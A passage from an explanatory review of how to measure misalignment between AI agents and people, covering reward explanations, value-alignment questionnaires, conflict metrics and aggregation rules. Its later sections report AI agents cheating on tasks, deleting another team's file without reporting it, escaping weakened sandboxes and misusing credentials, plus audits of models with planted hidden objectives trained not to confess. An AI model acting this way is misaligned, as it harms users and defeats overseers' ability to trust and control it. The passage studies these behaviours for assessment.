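| Moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddles | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The number of questions is small compared with the 81 to 144 cells in each grid. The new method broke no expectations, but this follows from its design, not from the experiment. The comparison method is a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the true one. It could not ask questions, so the last column mostly shows the benefit of asking them. Another method that does ask questions solved no instances within 30 minutes.

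The guarantee assumes that the algorithm knows the person's picture of the agent and its surroundings exactly, and that the person answers correctly. The first assumption is harder to meet. In the loading bay example, an assessor who knew that the user believed the door was locked could simply have told them that it wasn't.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax this assumption by working with a set of possible pictures. They study what people don't ask for because they think it is bound to happen. In their example, a tourist who has never heard of the metro asks for a plan to reach an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, so they don't ask for the walk, and a planner that knows about the metro may send them underground.

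A bottleneck is a state that every successful path must pass through. The method collects the bottlenecks from all the possible pictures and looks for a policy that visits them all, and it asks the person only if there isn't one. People may not be able to list their unstated goals, but Tulli and colleagues assume that they can recognise one when asked. The planner must track which bottlenecks the robot has visited, and each one doubles the number of states, so ten bottlenecks make the planning problem 1,024 times larger.

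### Requests based on a false belief

People who instruct software agents often have a wrong picture of the agent's surroundings too. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who sees a missing-package error and asks an agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

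Researchers examined records of real coding sessions and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. Agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. This figure probably somewhat understates how well the agents did, because in some of the other cases they asked for clarification, which can be the right response.

For a more controlled test, the researchers built 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. They asked six models for either a solution alone or the user's likely belief and a solution. Working out the belief first raised the average solution score by 13.0 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 11.6 for Qwen3.8-27B. A language model scored the solutions, and it agreed with human raters on 83% of those they checked. These models can often work out what the user wrongly believes, but they don't reliably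 use that knowledge when someone just asks for help. An assessor should therefore test how an agent responds to requests that rest on mistaken beliefs.

### Changing the behaviour or the picture

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) calls an agent explicable if an observer correctly understands its intention. It treats expected behaviour and explanation as two ways to achieve this. The delivery robot can take the route people expect or explain why it took another. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses explanation when a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world.

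If the robot reports before its first trip that it can now go through the bay door, the user can also add the missing penalty.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide explanations of a reward into two kinds. Feature-space explanations show all the features and their weights, a subset of them, or broader concepts that combine them. Policy-space explanations show behaviour, such as the best and worst trips or the agent's choices in important states. Even people who understand the features may not work out how the weights affect the robot's route.

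They also proposed four tests of whether a person has understood. Suppose the robot has learned a penalty of 1.9 per wet patch, and its user believes the penalty is 5.

| Test | What the person does | User's score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes how the robot decides | 1 |
| Feature selection | Picks the robot's features from a list and weights them | 1 |
| Preferences | Predicts which of two trips the robot prefers | 0.67 |
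| Best demonstration | Shows the best trip under the robot's reward | 0.98 |

The first two tests check only which features matter and which of any two matters more. The user gets both right, since a wet patch is worse than a minute at either weight. In the preference test, the user gets one of the three pairs wrong, A against B. The demonstration test uses regret under the robot's reward, where A and B differ by only 0.1. (The rewards here are negative, so the formula needs the absolute value of the best return. Otherwise a wrong answer scores above 1.) All the scores but one are close to perfect, but the user still expects the robot to take B when it takes A.

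In the experiments that followed, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. Showing the reward directly worked at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information increased workload. Using broader concepts was the next most effective, and it reduced workload when the reward was complex. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes this trade-off between understanding and workload mathematically, with a method that generates concepts by balancing how much they convey against how complex they are.

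Explanations can easily fail to improve people's understanding of an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people tried to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Each saw a map of what the agent attended to, bars showing the types of reward it predicted, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. An assessor who relies on an explanation to correct people's expectations should therefore test whether it has done so.

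### Feature alignment and policy alignment

A person and a robot can agree about what matters but disagree about what to do. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four metrics of reward alignment for settings where nobody can directly observe the person's true reward. Sanneman tested them with human participants in an experiment described in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023). A factor analysis, which groups scores that tend to rise and fall together, gave two components: feature alignment, which is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment, which is how similar their policies are for a given reward function.

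In the loading bay, the user and the robot use the same two features with the same weights, so feature alignment on the written reward is perfect. But given that reward, the user would take B and the robot takes D, so policy alignment is poor. Conversely, the robot with a penalty of 3 per wet patch has the wrong weight but takes the right route in the first building.

An assessor needs both figures, because good policy alignment in one building is weak evidence about another, and good feature alignment is weak evidence if the person is wrong about what the robot can do. The factor analysis supports measuring the two separately, but it doesn't show how high either must be before the robot is safe.

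### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

Some researchers ask users directly whether an agent seems aligned with them. Until recently most used their own questions, which made the results hard to compare. In October 2026, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues published a standard questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They define perceived value alignment as the extent to which a person perceives that an agent's values, goals and preferences match their own, after observing its behaviour. The definition builds on *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers that describes alignment as an ongoing process.

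Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 questions from earlier studies and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated these for relevance, which left 106. A first sample of 607 people watched or read one of six scenarios and rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a household robot and a medical robot that enforces health goals against the user's will. The researchers removed careless responses and analyzed the remaining 518. The answers fell into two groups, and a second sample of 259 people confirmed this structure for the final 13 items.

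Value understanding has eight items, such as "[This system/agent] knows why I prefer a certain action." Value manifestation has five, such as "The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task." The manifestation items are all worded negatively, so the scorer replaces each answer $x$ with $6 - x$. The overall score is the average of the two group averages.

Both groups of items have high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation). To test whether the scale responds to misalignment, the researchers compared a car that makes a risky left turn with one that waits, and a travel agent that sends the user to London, Ontario, with one that plans a trip to London, England. The 658 participants rated the better agent higher on manifestation, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent. The differences in understanding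 were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

These effects are large for comparing groups, but a single rating is weak evidence. If the scores are normally distributed, a random viewer of the careful car gives a higher manifestation score than a random viewer of the risky car only about 72% of the time. Hegemann and colleagues also say the scale has no reference values yet, so it can compare two systems but can't show whether either scores high enough.

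A six-item short form correlates at 0.96 with the full score. It was slightly less sensitive than the full version, and the difference in understanding between the two cars was no longer significant when measured with it. The researchers tested the short form on the same data they had used to choose its items, so it may do somewhat worse on new data.

The items may split into two groups partly because of their wording. Every remaining understanding item is worded positively and every manifestation item negatively, so a person who tends to agree with statements scores high on understanding and low on manifestation. Someone who strongly agrees with all 13 items scores 5 for understanding and 1 for manifestation. A version that mixes positive and negative items in both groups would show how much of the split comes from the wording.

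### What users can't see

Users can judge only what they observe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes this precise. After an observation $o$, a person assigns a probability $b(\xi \mid o)$ to each trajectory $\xi$ that might have produced it. If $G(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward by the person's own standards, their evaluation is

$$\sum_\xi b(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

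Suppose the delivery user sees only that the parcel arrives after 5 minutes and that the robot is dry. They think the bay door is locked, so they assume the robot took B and made good time. They assign a cost of about 5 to a trip they would rate at 105 if they knew the route. They might strongly disagree that the outcome mismatched their aim and give the robot the best possible manifestation score. As long as they think the robot can't go through the bay, their ratings can't show how much they would mind if it did.

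The validation of the scale doesn't address this problem, because the faults in both pairs of scenarios were plainly visible. Training an agent on the score would make the problem worse. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to seem understanding without being so, and they recommend combining the score with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

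### Pleased users and worried users

The more dangerous error is for users to be pleased with a misaligned agent, because nobody then has a reason to investigate. High ratings should therefore not count towards approval unless the people who gave them knew what the agent had done. An assessor could collect ratings after a normal trial, show the same users a full record of the trips, and collect ratings again. If the ratings fall sharply, the first ones were high because users hadn't seen everything the robot did, and the assessor should postpone approval until the robot avoids what they objected to. If the ratings stay high, they are better evidence, though only for the trips in the record.

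A worried user of an aligned agent is likely to complain, which at least starts an inquiry. The assessor first has to find out whose picture is right, because the user may know something that the robot doesn't. A user who worries that the robot will drive through water on route A is right if its camera misses wet patches. If the robot's picture is correct, the worry is a poor reason to retrain it. When a colleague wrongly thinks the floor on A is dry and reports every trip along B as a fault, a robot that took A to satisfy them would have a regret of 3 on each trip. An explanation would cost much less. (The user and the colleague may also want different things, which no explanation can settle.)

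A false expectation can be a good reason to delay operation even if the agent does exactly what its user wants. The colleague who expects the robot on route A may leave a ladder across route B or step into the corridor without looking. The robot's design can encourage such mistakes if it suggests abilities that the robot lacks. Before approving the robot for that building, the assessor should check that the people who share corridors with it can predict the behaviour their safety depends on. If they can't, the robot could start on a route that nobody else uses while they learn how it behaves.

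## Whose expectations count when people disagree?

People who understand a robot well can still want different things from it. The measures so far have mostly taken one person's wishes as the standard. A robot in a shared building must satisfy many people, so an assessor needs a way to measure how much their goals conflict and a rule for deciding whether the robot is safe to operate despite the conflict.

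### The chance that two agents conflict

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, adapted a model of public controversy to this problem. They count both people and AI systems as agents. Each agent holds at most one goal in each problem area, such as how the robot should cross the building. Each pair of goals has a conflict probability $c$, from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones. Misalignment in a problem area is the chance that two different agents, picked at random from $n$, hold incompatible goals:

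$$M = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} c(g_i, g_j)$$

If all the goals exclude one another, only the size of each group matters. With $n_g$ agents holding goal $g$, the formula becomes

$$M = \frac{\sum_{g < g'} 2\, n_g\, n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in the delivery robot's building want it to take the fastest route, and 40 want it to keep out of wet corridors. Then 60 × 40 = 2,400 of the 4,950 pairs of people disagree, so the score is 2,400 / 4,950, or about 0.485.

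The maximum score depends on the number of goals. Disagreement peaks when $k$ exclusive goals divide the population evenly, and the score is then $n(k-1)/(k(n-1))$. For large populations this is close to $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.9 for ten. A score of 0.485 is therefore near the maximum with two goals but only moderate with ten. Kierans and colleagues call $(k-1)/k$ an upper bound, but small populations can exceed it. For example, two people with opposed goals score 1.

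To combine several problem areas, the model multiplies each pair's conflict in each area by $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the weights from 0 to 1 that the two agents give the area, and then averages over areas. If either agent gives an area zero weight, the pair adds nothing to the score there.

### Simulations and case studies

In five simulations by Kierans and colleagues, more goals and stronger conflicts raised the score, while a larger majority lowered it. The number of problem areas made no difference once the population was large, because the model averages over them. The researchers chose the goals, weights and conflicts themselves, so these results are a check on the arithmetic and not evidence about people.

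The first case study has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system, which tries to maximise the value of each purchase. The customer wants convenient, cheap groceries and wants to avoid buying household items on impulse. The researchers' weights and conflict values give these scores:

| Pair | Groceries | Household items |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.70 |
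| Retailer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26, which gives little hint of the 0.70 between the customer and the recommender.

In the other case study, a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian. The eight problem areas are events that a competition in the CARLA driving simulator penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a red light. Both parties want to avoid all of these events, but the researchers assumed that they might conflict over how to do so. The score for 1,000 cars and pedestrians stayed low for almost every mix of the two, even with maximum conflict. With the published weights, it peaked at about 0.11. Collisions with pedestrians alone would score up to 0.35, but the average also includes seven events that the researchers assumed matter little to the pedestrian.

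*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) has the car estimate risk separately from each road user's viewpoint. The car drives more cautiously when it judges that other road users are uncertain about its plans.

### Counting only the pairs that include the AI

Averaging over all pairs causes a more serious problem for a safety decision. Suppose 1,000 people agree and one AI has a goal that conflicts with theirs. Only 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs conflict, so the score is about 0.002, even though the AI conflicts with every person.

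An assessor should therefore count only the pairs that include the AI, which gives the average conflict between its goal and those of the $N$ people:

$$M_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(g_{\text{AI}}, g_i)$$

This is 1 in the example. The table shows both scores for an AI that joins the 100 people split 60 to 40.

| The AI's goal | All pairs | Pairs with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's goal | 0.483 | 0.40 |
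| The minority's goal | 0.487 | 0.60 |
| A goal that nobody shares | 0.495 | 1.00 |

The score for all pairs hardly changes from one AI to another, because it mostly measures disagreement among the people. The restricted score separates the three AIs clearly, but even the best of them conflicts with 40% of people. A robot in a shared corridor can't pursue a different goal for each person, as a chatbot perhaps could, so a rule that required a score near zero would reject every robot.

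Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures goals at a single moment, ignores differences in power, and leaves open how to learn an agent's goals. The model also treats a person with no goal as compatible with everyone, so a patient who has never thought about robots would count as aligned with a robot that blocks the fire exit. Kierans and colleagues advise against making some agents more likely to be picked than others, for reasons of fairness. Using only the pairs that include the AI respects this concern, since each person still counts equally.

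### Averages and the worst-off person

The score measures disagreement but doesn't specify how to act on it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) compares two common rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other, called least misery, picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. If two people rate option A 10 and 3 and option B 6 and 6, the first rule picks A (13 against 12) and least misery picks B (6 against 3).

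Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed. When nobody said who should choose the rule, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to keep that choice, the models recommended an option in one of 3,600 responses. All three could apply either rule correctly on request. An assistant that serves several people may therefore settle the trade-off between them without being asked to, but a simple instruction to leave the choice to them largely prevents this.

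Averaging can also happen inside the agent's objective. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, then averaging the weights gives the objective that maximises average welfare, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out. That paper first scales each person's weight vector to the same length, which can change the result. Suppose 90 people in the delivery building assign a penalty of 1 per minute and 1 per wet patch, while 10 people on crutches assign 1 and 12. In the plain average, a wet patch counts as much as 2.1 minutes, so the robot takes the dry route B. After scaling, a wet patch counts as much as about 1.1 minutes, so the robot takes the wet route A. Scaling stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also discards how much more a wet floor matters to some people than to others.

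There is some evidence that strong objections carry useful information. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and trained language models on them after handling the disagreements in different ways. On the researchers' scale, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged each response's ratings, and 0.158 when they took a majority vote. It fell by only 0.039 when they kept just the responses on which all raters agreed, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so this left little training data. Averaging and majority voting both give each response a single rating, so averaging probably did better because it reflects how strongly the outvoted raters objected.

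An average can also hide which groups a model serves badly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a reward model was trained on the pooled choices of three groups. The model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, which is worse than a coin flip. It was right 56% of the time for one group and about 40% for the other two. This is weak evidence about real people, because the raters were simulated and the "majority" group was no larger than the "minorities".

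OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people agreed roughly 80% of the time with rankings that an AI model derived from the company's rules for model behaviour. The figure would be the same whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of the people disagreed with all of them. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for later research.

*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), kept people's reasons as well as their rankings. The full version averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, some of them contradictory, and a shorter version keeps at most four compatible ones. The two versions matched the crowd's combined ranking about equally well, on 75% and 76% of pairs of responses. But Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views. Comparing it with the combined ranking would be unlikely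 to reveal what minorities lost, because that ranking is itself an average.

### One approval decision under several rules

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether the delivery robot may operate in its corridors during the day. The alternatives are to run it only at night, send it along an outside path, or have no robot. The 100 people affected are staff and patients, who rate each option from 0 to 10 and accept any option they rate 5 or more. Staff rate daytime operation 9, but patients rate it 2, the lowest of their four ratings.

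Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules for this kind of decision, including two vetoes. Under the proportional veto, a group $S$ can block an option that none of its members accepts if

$$\frac{|S|}{n} > 1 - b$$

where $b$ is the share of options that every member prefers to it. If an option is a group's last choice of four, $b$ is 0.75, so the group needs more than 25% of the population. The approval-weighted veto divides $|S|$ by the number of people who accept the option instead of by $n$. This makes blocking easier when support is weak, and in the hospital the patients need just over 20%.

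| Rule for approving daytime operation | 10 patients | 22 patients | 30 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of people accept it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The average rating is at least 5 | Yes (8.3) | Yes (7.5) | Yes (6.9) |
| No group uses a proportional veto | Yes | Yes | No |
| No group uses an approval-weighted veto | Yes | No | No |
| The worst-off group's rating is at least 5 | No | No | No |
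| Constraint: no robots near people who can't step aside | No | No | No |

Dong and colleagues' experiments suggest that these differences matter in practice. They tested the rules on 319 contests from CoVal, in which people ranked four AI responses, and 60 cases built from a survey on who should have priority for a donated kidney. In 50 CoVal contests and 37 kidney cases, the majority rule passed at least one option that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. A rule based on average ratings did so in 12 CoVal contests and 27 kidney cases. In 52 CoVal contests and all 60 kidney cases, the proportional veto passed options that fewer than half of people accepted. The approval-weighted veto made neither mistake, as their proofs guarantee.

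However, both vetoes depend on which options are listed. If the hospital adds two options that patients like even less than daytime operation, such as a faster robot and a pair of robots, patients prefer only half of the options to daytime operation, and neither veto blocks it even with 30 patients. Whoever writes the list can therefore weaken a minority's veto without changing anyone's opinion. Dong and colleagues also assume that people rate the options truthfully, but a group that understands the rule could gain by exaggerating its objections.

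The worst-off rule gives 10 patients as much power as 30, but its result depends on how the assessor defines the groups. If the assessor puts the 10 patients in one group with the staff, their average is 8.3 and the robot passes. Small groups are also hard to measure. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested a method that trains a language model to serve its worst-off group. The minority's score fell by 12% when its share of the data dropped from 20% to 1%. The score fell by 5.5% with a method that also learns from what the groups have in common. An assessor using the worst-off rule should therefore collect extra ratings from small groups.

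A constraint applies whatever the ratings are, so it protects people who are too few to use a veto. It can also forbid something that everyone affected would accept. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers should put a non-negotiable floor ahead of preferences, and acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report what they constrain, who defined the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. In the hospital, the staff who run the robot shouldn't write the constraint alone, because patients bear most of the risk of a collision.

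### Who is on the panel

Every rule except the constraint needs ratings, and the choice of raters can change the verdict. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images. Each image received 20 to 30 ratings. They then repeatedly drew panels of five raters, a common size for safety evaluations, and averaged each panel's ratings. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, 24 to 28 were likely to fail with a panel of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters but pass with a panel drawn from everyone else.

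That is about 6% of the images, so most verdicts didn't depend on the panel in this way. Demographic group is also a weak guide to what one person thinks. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was only 0.55. The hospital would probably do better to recruit people by their exposure to the robot, such as those who use crutches or work nights, than by demographic group alone. It should also choose the panel, the options and the rule before anyone rates the robot, because otherwise it could pick whichever combination gives the answer it wants.

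## How is the gap measured in agents built on large AI models?

An assessor can read the delivery robot's reward function and find the penalties for each minute and each wet patch. Developers of an agent built on a large language model first train the model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. These rewards shape the model's parameters, often billions of them, but the finished agent doesn't store a reward function that anyone can read.

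Most of the measures described so far don't work in this situation, at least in their exact forms. A reward distance needs two reward functions, the polytope test needs reward weights or honest answers about preferences, and a robot that estimates its own regret needs a list of candidate rewards. An assessor can fit a reward to a language model's behaviour, as Bou and colleagues did, but this is useful only if the model pursues something consistently.

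Researchers disagree about whether large AI models have consistent goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that training could give capable models internal goals that they would keep pursuing in unfamiliar situations. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that more capable models made fewer contradictory choices, which fits this view. Other evidence suggests that models have a looser collection of habits. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random the longer the models worked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe simulated hacking exercises in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

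Neither side's evidence is decisive. A model can choose consistently between tasks without having any overall goal, and it can say one thing and do another while steadily pursuing one goal. The dispute affects how far a measurement extends. If an agent has a stable objective, an auditor who identifies it can predict behaviour in untested settings, but if the agent has only habits that depend on the setting, a measured rate is informative mainly about similar settings.

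### Auditing the reward model

During training, many developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, which gives people a reward they can examine. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) proposed three checks on such a model.

One study compared a small reward model before and after training on a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues. In each pair, a person had chosen one dialogue and rejected the other. A language model labelled each dialogue for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence.

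The first check, feature imprint, estimates how many points the reward model gives for each feature:

$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, $\alpha$ is a baseline for the prompt, $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the features don't explain. The imprint $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points a feature adds if the others stay the same. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but eloquent text still earned extra points. The regression recovers something like the delivery robot's weights, but only for features the auditor thought to list.

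Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the rejected dialogue the higher score. It fell from 43% before training to 26% after. In about 8% of pairs, training turned a correct ranking into a wrong one. The last check, robustness, involves rewriting the dialogues slightly and scoring them again. Rewriting them in a more positive tone often increased the disagreement with people.

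Errors by the reward model probably don't account for all of the 26%. The language model that did the labelling agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked wrongly. The two models were trained separately, so some of the human choices may be doubtful, although both models could also be making the same mistakes.

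The reward model had only 435 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The method would work on a larger model, but it tests only the training signal, and an agent can still find and exploit the rare responses that a good reward model overrates.

### Looking for a planted objective

Auditors looking for a model's real objective have no known answer to check their findings against, so researchers train a model to have a particular objective and see whether auditors can find it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that found the hidden objective could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

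In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a benchmark. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open language model, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

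An investigator agent, itself a language model, questioned each target and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools.

| Tools for the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
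| Chat, plus raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus opening words that the target has to continue | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found 83% to 87% of the behaviours learned from documents. Its gains were modest for behaviours learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but hardly helped with behaviours learned from example conversations.

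The averages also don't show differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the automated auditor's records, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the tendency to defer in 41. An assessor is therefore likely to learn more by changing tools than by repeating the same audit.

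These success rates probably overstate how well the method would work as a safety check. The investigator had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. Objectives that arise by accident may also leave fewer traces than planted ones.

Suppose 10% of the models an assessor receives have a hidden objective, and the audit detects 58% of them and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.5%, which is useful but far from proving that it has none.

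### Misbehaviour rates

Testers can also count how often an agent does something its users or developers would reject, without determining the agent's objectives. The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks, which measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

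OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most published safety figures come from the developers, but Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings.

Differences this large are informative, but an average can hide a weak spot, as it did with the delivery robot's few wet trips. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8%, but if that scenario resembles its intended job, the relevant rate is 20%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports Gray Swan's argument that the target should be very close to 0%, because cheating when little is at stake is a warning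 about situations where more is at stake.

Anthropic's sandbox test more narrowly measures whether an agent takes advantage of a sandbox that testers have deliberately weakened. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the tasks could be completed only by escaping, so the test put strong pressure on the agent to escape.

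Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described what is probably a version of the same test. According to Clubic's French account, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the researchers built 26 sandboxes with flaws that were easy to find, so that the result would depend on the agent's choices rather than its hacking skill. Each agent got a routine maintenance task, with something useful outside the sandbox. Some instructions stressed urgency or told the agent to look everywhere, but none gave it permission to leave. The agents ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

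The researchers distinguished looking outside the sandbox from misusing what was there. They defined misuse as a use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. In a typical case, an agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task permitted this.

| What the testers counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
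| Looking outside the sandbox, or trying to | Four recent Claude models, including Mythos 5.2 | 21% to 32% |
| Using credentials or files from outside | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Misusing what was outside | The same four recent models | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a reader could truthfully say that nearly the same agent misbehaves in about 1% of runs or in more than 20%, depending on the definition of misbehaviour. Reports of a misbehaviour rate should therefore include the definition used, just as reports of normalised regret should include its range.

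Testers also need to decide whether a run contains misbehaviour. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of the task or breaks the rules. UK AISI uses a language model to read the record of each run and flag violations, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model can miss some. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check the cheating its own tool detected, which removes false positives but doesn't find cases the tool missed.

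Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, builds the rules into the test environment so that no judge is needed. In one task, an agent completes jobs using its own computing power and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The software lets the agent exceed the limit but records every request, so a program can check the whole history. Each task has a solution that follows the rules and a shortcut that breaks them but earns more than any permitted solution could.

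Shen trained a small language model on tasks of this type and rewarded it only for completed work. The trained model did more real work, so an assessor who looked only at output would have recorded an improvement, but it also broke the rules more often. When a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, it took a profitable shortcut in 97.9% of runs on the outside-service task.

Deducting a fixed penalty from the reward for any violation changed this. In theory, the best permitted solution earns the most reward whenever the penalty exceeds the extra reward from the shortcut. On 32 new tasks with changing requirements, the share of runs completed without a violation rose from 53.1% to 89.1%, and the agents still did all the work. However, the method covers only rules that someone has written as code.

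### Did the agent stay within its authority?

Many safety scores count how often a model refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that this measure works for a chatbot but not for an agent. A chatbot's reply does harm through its text, so withholding the text prevents the harm. The harm in deleting a user's account depends on whether anyone authorised the deletion, which the command doesn't show.

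They propose three separate conditions for an action $a$:

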